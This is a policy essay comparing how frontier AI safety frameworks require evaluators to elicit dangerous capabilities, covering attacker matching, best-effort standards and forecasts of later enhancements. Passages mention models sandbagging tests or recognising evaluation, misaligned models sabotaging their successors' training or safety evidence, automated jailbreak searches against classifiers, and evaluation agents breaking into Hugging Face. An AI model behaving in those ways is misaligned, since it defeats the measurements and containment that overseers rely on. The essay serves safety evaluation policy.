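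Every attacker has limits, but a developer needs to match the limit of the strongest attacker that matters, and that limit has been rising. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) added a threshold for models that substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. For models that can automate research, Anthropic now recommends that developers make a strong argument covering all users, including teams backed by top-tier states. Such a state may be able to outspend the developer, and matching it would take all the effort the developer can make. The standard therefore saves effort mainly for thresholds about novices and small groups.

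Extrapolation is the weakest part of the argument. It works best for factors that evaluators can vary, such as the inference budget. If success on a cyber benchmark has risen steadily through several doublings of the budget, it is reasonable to project two more. Gains from ingenuity can't be projected this way, because a new scaffold or a cleverly chosen set of training examples can produce a sudden improvement, and evaluators can't predict its size from results obtained without it.

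A small test team also has to represent everyone who might attempt an attack. To rule out a success rate of one in 1,000 or higher with 95% confidence, evaluators need about 3,000 failures in a row, which at $10 a run costs an affordable $30,000. But if 1,000 novices each made 100 attempts, a success rate of one in 100,000 would give them a 63% chance of at least one success between them. Ruling out that rate with the same confidence would require about 300,000 failures in a row and cost $3 million for a single task. The calculation treats attempts as independent, which probably makes the test results look more reassuring than they should, since real attackers try different methods and copy whatever works.

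The best evidence that a developer can match a large group of outside testers comes from jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company worried in February that it might one day face actors more sophisticated than it could simulate. It set a goal of developing an internal method that would find at least as much as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for jailbreaks. It built an automated system and compared it with the bounties it ran between April and September against its biological-weapons classifiers, which block dangerous requests. In October it declared that it had met the goal.

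This is encouraging about numbers, since automation can evidently do the work of many people. It is less informative about capability elicitation, because a successful jailbreak is much easier to recognise than a workable pathogen design. Anthropic could also compare its findings with the crowd's, whereas no developer has a similar record of what a weapons programme obtained from a model.

Developers also have to extrapolate over time, since an attacker may have years to work on a model. Under version 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month. Regular retesting helps as long as the developer controls access, and Anthropic added informal forecasts for the period between tests. Microsoft originally promised to repeat its deeper assessment, which includes elicitation, at least every six months. Under the current version of its framework,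 it repeats that assessment when a deployed model's risk profile changes materially, for instance because users can now fine-tune it. Microsoft still runs general benchmarks every six months to track progress in fine-tuning and tools. But if an attacker builds a new scaffold for one kind of cyberattack, general benchmarks may not reflect it and the deployed model stays the same, so the scaffold may not trigger a deeper assessment.

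For stolen weights, the original extrapolation has to hold for as long as the model remains dangerous.

### Risks without an outside attacker

The premise that harm comes from misuse is false for some of the risks these frameworks cover. Version 2.2 had two thresholds for AI research: the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, and the ability to cause a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. The people who would use a model for this are Anthropic's own staff, not attackers. The elicitation clause still applied to these thresholds, though the words "if relevant" after "actors" suggest that Anthropic saw the difficulty. Anthropic could rule out both thresholds by showing that a model fell short of an earlier checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. The checkpoint specifies which tasks to test, but not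 whose scaffold and budget the model should have.

The standard could be applied to a different attacker, such as a rival state that steals the weights to speed up its own AI research. This threat is realistic, but testing for it would not measure how much the model speeds up research inside Anthropic. The thief would not necessarily have Anthropic's code, its research tools or its engineers' experience of working with the model. A test that matched the thief's resources could therefore find almost no speed-up even if the model were already speeding up Anthropic's research.

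Two recent judgements about this risk relied on other evidence, and no estimate of an attacker's budget could have settled either one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public company data and found it plausible that models from July had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A few days later, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic declared a research threshold met because of the progress it expected.

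When a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developer did not intend, the nearest thing to an attacker is the model itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats misalignment as a separate threat model and considers catastrophic harm from outside use unlikely compared with harm from internal use. Anthropic's current policy describes the danger as sabotage, in which a model used widely inside an AI company could manipulate how its successors are trained or the evidence about their safety. Evaluators could sensibly try to match the permissions, tools and computing power the model has in internal use, but neither Anthropic's old clause nor Microsoft's provides for this.

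Even matching an attacker's resources might not be enough if the model is misaligned. Attackers and evaluators both want a model's best performance, so a model that deliberately does badly in tests may do just as badly for a criminal who asks for the same help. The test would then accurately measure how much the model would help the criminal, but underestimate what it could do for its own ends. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its assessment that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and might more often recognise that they are being tested.

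Microsoft added another of these cases to its framework in February 2026, when it began tracking loss of control alongside advanced autonomy. The critical level for advanced autonomy is the full automation of AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labour. The definitions of both capabilities describe what the model can do and don't mention an actor. Microsoft is still researching how to evaluate loss of control before deployment and what level of risk to accept. Its elicitation clause still ties the effort to the resources of "actors in threat models", but there may be no such actor when a model escapes control.

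## Best available effort

Under a best-available-effort standard, evaluators use the strongest elicitation known at the time of testing, regardless of who might later use the model. They don't need to describe an attacker or estimate their budget. If a better scaffold exists, they test with it, even if no criminal could obtain it. OpenAI's first framework came close to a pure version of this standard. Its current framework combines the standard with attacker matching, while the EU's code of practice treats an attacker's effort as a minimum.

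### The worst known case

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023, OpenAI planned to assess each kind of risk with a "worst known case" model, meaning one tailored to that risk. It would test base models with strong, tailored prompts, and versions without safeguards that were fine-tuned for the particular misuse. The headings of a sample scorecard specify the "best known capability elicitation techniques", both with and without safeguards.

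OpenAI planned to fine-tune models for its evaluations even when users would not be able to do so, and this passage does not limit evaluators to what an attacker could do. A hacking test would therefore include a version of the model trained for hacking, even if OpenAI intended to offer the model only through a chat window.

OpenAI (2023) said it would test enhanced models to cover the worst case "we know of". Its examples of enhancements were fine-tuning, tailored prompts and "language model programs", roughly what evaluators now call scaffolds, and it set no inference budget. Because the standard covers only known techniques, it would include one that OpenAI's staff had read about but not yet built, but not one that a rival had kept secret.

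### Section 3.1 of the current framework

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is still current, although OpenAI has been rewriting it since August 2026. Under the elicitation clause in section 3.1, OpenAI's evaluations "are intended to approximate" the full capability that the adversary in the threat model could extract from the model OpenAI plans to deploy. This commitment is weaker than Anthropic's former promise to demonstrate that researchers could not get useful results, because OpenAI would still meet it if it honestly tried to approximate that capability and failed.

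The evaluators are to use the "highest-capability tier of system settings". If a product lets users choose how long a model reasons, for example, the evaluators pick the top setting. An outsider could easily check this from a good test report. But the phrase doesn't specify how many attempts the model gets or when the evaluators end a run. In the AI Security Institute's cyber tests, success was still rising at 50 million tokens per attempt, so two teams using the same top setting but different token limits could get quite different results. It is also unclear whether the top tier includes settings that only OpenAI's staff can use.

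The evaluators must also use a version of the model with "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals" on the tests, which may mean training a separate variant. OpenAI gives no figure for "negligible", but anyone with the transcripts could count the refusals. That count wouldn't include sandbagging, in which a model answers but deliberately does badly. OpenAI lists sandbagging elsewhere, among the risks it is still researching. It proposes finding an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging, or else using a conservative upper bound on how the model would score if it tried.

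The phrase "best presently-available scaffolds" sets a best-effort standard. "Presently" ties the requirement to the date of the test. "Best" is harder to apply, because a scaffold that is excellent for one task may be poor for another, as Kim and colleagues found with teams of agents. The clause doesn't require evaluators to try several scaffolds on each task, but they can't otherwise know which is best for building an exploit or planning a laboratory procedure.

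OpenAI's 2023 plan required evaluators to fine-tune models, but they may now skip this for a model that people can reach only through OpenAI's products. OpenAI tailors its elicitation to the "level of expected access", and gives fine-tuning as an example of what to do if it will release the weights. Letting users fine-tune an existing model is also a change that can lead to new tests.

This saves effort, but it leaves out thieves, who can fine-tune whatever they steal. OpenAI could reply that strong security makes theft unlikely. However, the framework requires its "High" standard of security only for models that reach the High threshold. A model might test below High because nobody fine-tuned it, and then lack the security that would have justified not fine-tuning it. (OpenAI may of course protect such a model just as well anyway.)

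OpenAI says these measures are meant to approximate "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors". The clause therefore contains two standards, because it calls for the best available scaffolds but aims to match an attacker. The two agree as long as the strongest expected attacker has tools about as good as the best ones available. If OpenAI has a much better scaffold that it hasn't released, the wording on scaffolds seems to require evaluators to use it, even though matching an attacker wouldn't. If a state programme could steal the weights and spend a year fine-tuning them, matching that attacker seems to require more than the listed measures.

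Combining the two standards is practical because describing an attacker is difficult, as Anthropic's and Microsoft's clauses show, and using the best available tools is a simple way to approximate the strongest one. But OpenAI gives no rule for cases where the two standards conflict. In the framework's introduction, it also describes another aim, to measure "the full extent of model capabilities", which doesn't refer to an adversary. That aim would better suit the threshold for AI self-improvement, since the High level concerns how much a model helps OpenAI's own researchers.

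The clause also covers evaluations of very different depth. Every covered model goes through automated "scalable evaluations". If the results stay below preset levels, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, may conclude that the model is below the threshold and ask for no further evidence. OpenAI uses "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming and laboratory studies, to check the automated tests periodically and to gather more evidence when the group wants it. A weakly elicited automated test can therefore lead the group to skip a deep dive that would have exposed the test's weakness. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, notes that the framework doesn't discuss the details of the evaluations, so readers can't tell how much elicitation goes into the automated ones.

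### The EU's code of practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, is a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Appendix 3.2 commits companies that sign the safety chapter to "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Their techniques must minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of the model deceiving its evaluators. The Code lists fine-tuning, prompting, and adapting the inference budget, rate limits, scaffolds and tools only as examples, so fine-tuning isn't compulsory in every case.

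The Code then requires evaluators to match, at a minimum, the elicitation abilities of the relevant misuse actors and the context in which the developer expects people to use the model, for instance with equivalent scaffolds and tools. The state of the art still applies when the attackers are weak, which avoids the conflict in OpenAI's clause.

The minimum on expected use covers ordinary users, whom a standard based on matching attackers leaves out. If a developer plans to build the model into a coding agent, evaluators need to test it with a comparable agent. The same applies to systems in which people already use similar models, if the developer knows of them and can't rule out similar use of its own model. The glossary defines "use" as use by the company or by other actors, so an agent system that the company plans for its own staff would seem to count too.

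The glossary defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of such models accept as best, and "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology beyond that. A company therefore can't meet the state-of-the-art standard just by copying its competitors. Running some elicitation experiments isn't enough either, since Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) already includes them among the ordinary steps of automated testing. METR (2025) included the state-of-the-art requirement in an example framework based on the Code.

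In the recitals, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's online edition *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories recognise that they will often need to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the risk. The lighter tests that companies run between full assessments don't have to follow Appendix 3.2.

Appendix 3.4 requires the company to give evaluators adequate access, including to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and adequate information, computing power, staff and engineering support. The computing budget has to allow for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. Engineers need enough time and money to find the bugs and refusals that lower a score. The Code states that giving evaluators at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. "Adequate" is imprecise, but OpenAI's section 3.1 doesn't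 mention evaluators' time or staff.

Appendix 3.2 refers only to "misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario" and doesn't specify their resources. The glossary is more precise about attackers who try to break into an organisation. It describes hostile operations by the equivalent of about ten experienced professionals, who spend several months and up to €1 million.

Companies' test reports give some idea of current practice. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares reports from eight developers with Appendix 3.2. Its entry for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 lists flexible token limits in cyber tests and results over five attempts in some weapons-related tests. This is evidence that Anthropic adjusted the budget, but not that the budget was state of the art. A developer can also follow good practice without an elicitation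 clause in its framework. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with strong elicitation in its tests of autonomous research and misalignment, months after Anthropic had dropped its clause.

### Amazon's outer bounds

In its Frontier Model Safety Framework, Amazon promises "maximal capability evaluations" to determine the "outer bounds" of a model's critical capabilities, followed by a separate evaluation of its safeguards. If a model reaches a threshold in the maximal evaluation, Amazon won't deploy it until appropriate safeguards are in place. In a report to the OECD, Amazon also says it puts its Nova models through maximal assessments.

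Nobody can do this literally, because a test can only establish a lower bound on what a model can do. A more sensible reading is that Amazon will try as hard as it can. But its evaluation section lists only kinds of tests, namely automated benchmarks, expert red-teaming and uplift studies, which compare people who have access to the model with people who don't. It doesn't mention scaffolds, inference budgets or fine-tuning. Amazon values benchmarks for their "apples-to-apples comparisons" between models. A fair comparison usually needs the same set-up for every model, but finding one model's limits requires whatever set-up suits it best.

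Amazon trains its models to resist malicious fine-tuning, so it evidently expects some customers to try it. This makes the absence of fine-tuning from the evaluation section more noticeable. Only Amazon's reports on particular models, such as the evaluation of Nova 2.0 Lite by Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), show what it counts as maximal.

### What counts as available

OpenAI's word "available" could mean public, known to the evaluation team, or existing anywhere in the company. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model can break into a hardened corporate network. If "available" means public, the evaluators try the leading published scaffolds and keep the one that works best. If it means known to the team, they must also use their own unpublished tools and perhaps implement promising techniques they have only read about. If it means existing anywhere in the company, they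 must find out what the product and research departments have built, get permission to use it, and probably get help from the engineers who understand it.

| Meaning of "available" | What evaluators must use | What the test can miss | What an outsider needs to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Published scaffolds and commercial products | Any better private tool | The test report and a survey of public tools |
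| Known to the evaluation team | Also the team's own tools and techniques it has heard of | Tools in other departments | The team's records |
| Existing anywhere in the company | Also unreleased tools from every department | Tools that only outsiders have | An inventory of internal tools |

Running many agents at once can make testing far more expensive. In the AI Security Institute's tests, a long run by one agent cost about $10, so ten attempts at each of 20 tasks would cost $2,000. If a research department had a scaffold that ran a thousand such agents at once, the same 200 attempts would cost $2 million. Anthropic has already used a thousand agents to check a mathematical proof, though a scaffold made for proofs might add little to a cyberattack.

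OpenAI's reference to threat actors supports reading "available" as publicly available, because outsiders can't use a scaffold that exists only inside the company unless they steal or recreate it. But the plain sense of "best presently-available" supports a wider reading that includes better tools the company has internally. The 2023 wording was a little clearer, since "we know of" covers unpublished techniques, but it left unclear whether "we" meant the whole company or only its evaluators, who may know less.

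Tying the standard to the team's knowledge perversely requires less of a team that knows less. The Code avoids this by referring to the forefront of research and technology, regardless of what the company itself has, so a developer that has fallen behind must catch up. Its definition is less clear about secret methods. A company with a private scaffold better than anything published could hardly claim to have worked at the forefront without using it, but competitors who don't know about the scaffold cannot be expected to match it.

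The choice between public and private tools may matter little in software engineering, where METR found no clear gain from Claude Code or Codex over its own scaffolds. It is likely to matter more for cyberattacks if the private tools come with much larger budgets.

Availability also depends on the schedule. A scaffold that takes three weeks to adapt isn't available to a team that must report within a week. Neither OpenAI's clause nor Amazon's rules out a short schedule as an excuse, though the Code's 20 business days partly address this.

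### Objections and replies

To meet a duty to make the best effort, evaluators only need to determine which side of the threshold a model is on. Searching for its maximum capability seems to have no stopping point, because there is always another scaffold to try. OpenAI more or less concedes this when it calls any one-time elicitation a lower bound. Evaluators can stop as soon as the model demonstrates the threshold capability. They can also stop if it is so far below the threshold that no plausible enhancement would close the gap, which is roughly what the Code's exception for conclusive results allows. If neither is the case, a developer can stop trying to prove the model safe and apply stricter controls, as OpenAI did in August when it could not rule out that Astra was over the Critical threshold.

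Some models will still look fairly safe, but not conclusively so. For these, evaluators could keep trying new elicitation methods until several in a row add almost nothing to the score. This rule can fail because an untried method may still raise the score, as fresh attempts did on HealthBench, but a developer could at least write the rule down before testing begins.

Cost is a stronger objection to some tests than to others. Automated cyber tests are cheap unless they use very large teams of agents. Laboratory studies and studies with human novices are too slow and expensive to repeat for every scaffold. A developer can reserve them for models whose automated results come near the threshold, provided the automated tests use strong elicitation.

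The Code also requires less work from companies when a model closely resembles one already judged safe. This is sensible, but it is risky because companies establish the resemblance partly with lightweight benchmarks, which can fail to show that a newer model is better on long runs. The Code asks for a safety margin in this comparison, which helps if the margin is wide enough.

Large developers can probably afford a lot of elicitation. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%, and a few million dollars of extra testing is presumably a small expense by comparison.

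Release pressure may be harder to manage than cost. A developer that spends an extra month on elicitation can lose customers to one that doesn't, and OpenAI's framework gives more frequent releases as a reason to rely on automated tests. But in November 2026, OpenAI reported that its new safety requirements were slowing its releases and that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its standards. A leading developer can evidently accept some delay, at least after a serious incident. Evaluators can also save time by starting on earlier versions of the model.

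A phrase like "best available" gives evaluators little basis for objecting when a manager wants them to finish. A safety case, a structured argument from evidence about a risk, would give them more if it had to explain why the elicitation was sufficient. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI is working on a framework to codify the practice.

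Full-strength elicitation can also be dangerous, because it gives the best tools and a large budget to a model that seldom refuses requests. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI has since strengthened the sandboxes it uses to train and test models during research, and has disconnected the whole cluster from the internet. Isolation protects outsiders, but real attackers have internet access, so an isolated test may understate what they could do. Evaluators have to recreate the missing tools inside the sandbox as well as they can, or allow for the difference when they interpret the results.

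After testing a model with the best available tools, a developer can remove some of them, cut the budget and measure what a weaker actor would get. This is more reliable than extrapolating upwards from a weak test. Defenders of attacker matching would object that best effort can uncover abilities no real attacker could reach, but the developer can use the weaker tests to allow for this, and attackers catch up over time.

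This reply works better for tools than for people. Amazon's weapons threshold covers models that would enable a non-expert to produce and deploy a weapon, and OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry also concerns novices. Experts who test the model may mistake their own judgement for the model's ability. For these thresholds, evaluators should give the best scaffolds and a large budget to actual novices, but they still have to decide how long the novices may work.

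## Foreseeable enhancements and forecasts of later elicitation

Even the best elicitation measures a model only with the tools available at the time of the test. People later develop better scaffolds and training examples, which they can apply to the same model. A framework can account for this in two ways. It can require evaluators to include the enhancements they can reasonably expect, for instance by building a prototype of the scaffold that attackers will probably have next year. Or it can require a forecast of how much later elicitation will raise the result by a given date.

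### Reasonable foreseeability

Lawyers would call an enhancement that a developer ought to expect "reasonably foreseeable". The major frameworks hardly use the phrase this way. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "foreseeable" for the paths by which a model could cause severe harm. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* says that many catastrophic harms from loss of control may not be "reasonably foreseeable". The elicitation clauses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks don't contain the phrase. The EU's AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which concerns how people use a system more than how they improve it.

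Under the law of negligence in England and countries with similar legal systems, people must take care to avoid harm that a reasonable person in their position would have foreseen. Courts judge what was foreseeable by what people knew at the time. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two patients had become paralysed in 1947 after disinfectant seeped into their anaesthetic through invisible cracks in the glass. The court found no negligence because nobody knew in 1947 that this could happen. By analogy, a developer wouldn't be at fault for missing a technique that nobody had thought of.

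A person can be liable for harm without having foreseen exactly how it would happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into an open manhole and was burned in the resulting explosion. The boy won because burns from an unattended lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. A developer can likewise foresee that someone will write a better scaffold without knowing how it will work.

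A risk can also be foreseeable without being probable. The second *Wagon Mound* case (1966) concerned oil that leaked from a ship in Sydney Harbour and caught fire. The risk of fire was small, but the court held that a reasonable engineer would have acted on it because stopping the leak was easy.

The law is less helpful for setting the time horizon, because a court considers a harm that has already happened, whereas a framework has to fix the period in advance. A sensible period would run until the developer can next test the model and act on the result. For a model on the developer's own servers, that may be six months, and evaluators can probably list most of the tools in development. For stolen or published weights, it may be years, and evaluators can foresee only the kinds of enhancement: more fine-tuning, bigger budgets and better scaffolds. They would need a forecast to estimate how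 large the effects would be.

### Google's "likely" systems

Version 3.1 of Google's framework, from April 2026, comes closest to a foreseeability standard. Google's evaluators "seek to apply" appropriate scaffolding, inference compute and other augmentations to assess "systems that will likely be produced with the model". The test therefore covers what people are likely to build around the model in the future, as well as the model itself. The evaluators choose these systems based on the threats behind each threshold, so for a cyber threshold they would consider a hacking agent but could ignore a shopping assistant.

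"Likely" is narrower than "foreseeable", though, and the difference matters for severe harms. Suppose evaluators see a 20% chance that a criminal group will build a scaffold specialised for attacking power grids. This is foreseeable but not likely, so Google's wording would let them leave it out. If five such scaffolds each have an independent 20% chance of being built, there is a 67% chance that somebody builds at least one.

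The clause also has no end date. Even if it is read as running until the next full assessment, because Google sets its alert thresholds to give warning before then, that assessment has no fixed date. Google carries one out before the first external release of a new model, and repeats it for a later version only if the version has gained enough ability to undermine the case for accepting the risk. Google checks for this using the model's provenance, size, modality and benchmark scores, all of which may stay the same when an outsider writes a better scaffold. Google may test more often if progress is fast, and it monitors its models after release, but it might not notice the new scaffold until someone had misused it.

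Evaluators can approximate future enhancements when they test a current model. They can set an inference budget above what attackers can afford now, on the assumption that prices will fall. They can also give the model hints on the steps where it gets stuck, as a rough substitute for a scaffold that would have found those steps. If the model still fails with hints, a better scaffold alone is less likely to make it succeed.

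### Meta's "current ecosystem"

Version 2 of Meta's framework, also from April 2026, has evaluators account for "the tools and scaffolding in the current ecosystem" that could enhance the model. The earlier wording referred to the tools a particular threat actor might use. Evaluators no longer have to guess what one attacker could obtain, so Meta has in effect moved from matching an attacker towards best available effort. But "current" limits the clause to tools available at the time of the test, which leaves out future enhancements.

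The same section has unusually concrete rules for testing agents. Evaluators give the model a scaffold optimised for the task and read the transcripts for failures that would be easy to fix. They also give the agent plenty of tokens, and may stop either at the model's maximum context length (the most text it can take in at once) or when its score levels off. A scaffold that compresses the history can run far beyond the context length, as the AI Security Institute's did in its cyber tests, where success was still rising at 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stops at the context length may therefore comply with the rule while the score is still climbing. A score measured at the plateau is a better guide to what later attackers could achieve, because they would gain little just by using more tokens.

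Meta looks furthest ahead when it may release a model's weights or offer fine-tuning. In those cases, it trains the model in the dangerous domain to try to find an upper bound on its capabilities.

Meta's framework gives a reason to leave private scaffolds out of tests for one risk that Meta is still studying, AI control of machines such as drones. Meta could test with public scaffolds and assume that anyone with a highly effective private one also has the resources to build a specialised model or carry out the operation by hand. This assumption is plausible at the time of the test but becomes less so as people publish, leak and copy scaffolds.

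Meta presumes that minor later fine-tuning, scaffolding or tools do not change a model's risk rating. A series of minor improvements could add up to a major one without any single step triggering a new report. Larger changes that Meta makes itself do require a new report. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a version of Muse Spark that coordinates several agents while answering, and gives that version the same ratings as the original model. If a customer built a similar system on top of Muse Spark, Meta would have to reassess only under its more general promise to update a report when circumstances materially alter the risk.

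The 12-month outlook in Meta's framework is for periodic reviews of whether the framework itself is adequate, not for assessing any model. The framework may have a successor, as Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (October 2026) refers to a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework".

### Anthropic's informal forecasts

Until February 2026, Anthropic considered foreseeable enhancements and also forecast later elicitation. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a full assessment to establish that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements", so the assessment had to account for unsurprising advances. In a footnote, Anthropic also left headroom for the months after testing, in case a customer enhanced the model through Anthropic's fine-tuning products or a thief stole and improved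 it. It admitted there that estimating such effects was very difficult.

An exemption for surprising advances works only if someone records beforehand what they expect. Otherwise a developer can call any inconvenient advance surprising. The policy's forecasting clause could have provided that record. It required "informal forecasts" of whether further training and elicitation would improve the test results before the next full round of testing. Evaluators were to estimate how much widely available techniques might improve and how the model would then perform on the same tasks.

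It is sensible to require these two estimates, but the clause required little else. Anthropic didn't have to state probabilities, publish the forecasts or check them afterwards, and no forecast result obliged it to act. It hoped to improve the forecasts until it could rely on them to judge risk, which implies that it couldn't yet.

The forecasts extended to the next round of testing. That was due when a model's results improved as much as they would from a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms), or when six months' worth of new fine-tuning and elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic counted months because it had no measure of how much the methods added. The rule also covered existing models, so evaluators could in principle have retested the same model after six months and compared the result with the forecast. In practice, a newer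 model would often have replaced it by then. The newer model's score couldn't show whether the forecast was right, because it would reflect both better training and better elicitation.

### OpenAI's lower bound

OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on the capabilities that may emerge in real use and misuse. It accounts for this uncertainty in its assessments, monitors the field for new elicitation techniques, and will reassess its evaluations as needed.

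The statement about the lower bound is correct and more candid than anything in the other frameworks. But a lower bound is an awkward basis for clearing a model. If a model scores 40% and the threshold is 65%, knowing that its real ability is at least 40% doesn't show whether it is below the threshold. Showing that requires an estimate of how much higher its ability could be, and OpenAI doesn't specify how it makes one.

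OpenAI's promise to reassess evaluations is also ambiguous. It could mean retesting a released model with a new scaffold, or only updating the tests for the next model. OpenAI's examples of deployments that need testing include new frontier models, updates with unexpectedly large gains, and changes such as enabling fine-tuning or releasing weights, all of which are OpenAI's own actions. If someone outside OpenAI publishes a powerful scaffold, only the phrase "as needed" would require OpenAI to act, and it sets no deadline.

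Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends regularly updating cyber threat models, partly to keep up with how malicious actors use AI in practice. A developer could easily write a more definite trigger by committing to retest its released models whenever such an update adds a new kind of scaffold or tool.

If forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, OpenAI selects a version to test during development. These forecasts concern what training will produce, not what outsiders will later elicit from the finished model.

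| Framework | Later enhancements that count | Horizon | What leads to new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, version 3.1 | Systems that people will likely produce with the model | Not stated | A version with materially greater ability; more frequent tests are optional |
| Meta, version 2 | Mainly existing tools; extra training before a release of weights | Not stated for models | Major changes by Meta, or circumstances that alter the risk |
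| Anthropic, version 2.2 (replaced) | Unsurprising advances in widely accessible techniques | Next full round of tests | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of new methods |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Not specified; results are a lower bound | Not stated | New or changed deployments; otherwise "as needed" |

For a model on OpenAI's own servers, watching for new elicitation techniques and retesting may work better than forecasting, since measurements are usually more accurate. But OpenAI has to notice a new technique before an attacker uses it, and the framework doesn't specify who does the watching or how often OpenAI retests.

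### How to make and score a forecast

A usable forecast needs the trend in past scores, a list of expected enhancements and the date of the next test. In an invented example, a model solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks in January, the threshold corresponds to 65%, and the next test is in July.

The team first looks at three earlier models that it retested after six months with newer tools. It measures their gains in odds, the ratio of successes to failures, because a model that already solves 90% of the tasks has little room to improve in percentage points. Six months of new methods multiplied the three models' odds by 1.5, 2 and 2.5. The new model's odds in January are 40 to 60, or 0.67. The same gains would raise its success rate to 50%, 57% or 63% by July, all below the threshold.

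A research group is working on a better scaffold for such tasks, and early trials suggest that it would multiply the odds by another 1.5. With that scaffold, the three figures become 60%, 67% and 71%, and two of them are over the threshold. If the team gives the scaffold a 50% chance of being public by July and considers the three past gains equally probable, the model has a one-in-three chance of crossing the threshold before the next test, even though the January result had seemed comfortable at 25 points below it.

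In July the team retests the same model on the same tasks with the best tools then available. It can score the forecast with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the model crossed the threshold and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of one in three scores 0.44 if the model crossed and 0.11 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

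An underestimate is more dangerous than an overestimate, so the team could also name a score that it expects the July result to have only a 5% chance of exceeding, and track how often results exceed such scores across its forecasts. The size of any safety margin based on this score is a matter for the rules on safety buffers.

A single forecast is weak evidence of how accurate a developer's forecasts are, and a developer that tests three kinds of risk twice a year would need five years to collect 30 forecasts. It could build a record faster by testing old models with the tools available at the time, then with tools from six months later, and asking forecasters who haven't seen the results to predict the difference. This record would probably understate future gains, since the AI Security Institute found that newer models benefit more from large budgets than older ones did.

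The retest has to be as thorough as a test of a new model. If the July team makes a half-hearted effort with a model that the company no longer cares about, the forecast will look too high, and forecasters will learn to set later forecasts too low.

### How expectations have fared

No developer appears to have published forecasts of post-training gains alongside the scores that followed, although for 16 months Anthropic's policy required such forecasts. The forecasts that these frameworks depend on therefore have no track record. Evidence on AI progress more generally suggests that people underestimate it.

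In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had no models with Critical capabilities and expected to update its framework again before it reached that level. Less than 17 months later, it concluded that Astra was over the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, while the same version was still in force and a rewrite was unfinished. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam argues that the feedback loop of AI improving AI would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, but even he grants that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be the next to do so.

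Trends in benchmark scores can also underestimate new models. According to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026), Meta found that Muse Wonder Full outperformed the trend from its Muse Spark models, and attributed this to a stronger underlying model. Both errors are about new models, so they don't measure how much an old model can improve with better elicitation.

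The closest case to a failed forecast about elicitation involves inference budgets. For most of 2025, token caps seemed to matter little. An evaluator who assumed this would still hold in 2026 would have missed the roughly sevenfold gain in time horizon that the AI Security Institute got from a larger budget on cyber tasks.

Enhancements can also add less than expected. Claude Code and Codex, both commercial coding products, did not clearly outperform METR's own plainer scaffolds. A forecaster who added the same moderate allowance for enhancements to every estimate would have been too low on cyberattacks and too high on software engineering, so forecasts need to be specific to a kind of task and a kind of enhancement.

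Two sources of data on AI progress are of limited use for forecasting later elicitation. Fortune (2026) reports Meta's claim that its reinforcement learning now delivers "smooth, predictable gains". If so, Meta can predict what its own further training will add, but the gains from an outsider's new scaffold may not follow the same curve. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* announces that the company is publishing its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. This gives outsiders a trend from one model to the next, but a scaffold or a larger inference budget doesn't change a model's perplexity, so the trend can't show the effect of most later elicitation.

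Publishing forecasts would at least start a record. METR's example framework has a section for estimated timelines to higher risk tiers, and a developer could add estimates for its existing models there.

### When the weights are public

Both approaches are hardest to apply when a developer publishes a model's weights. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that Meta would not say whether it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3.

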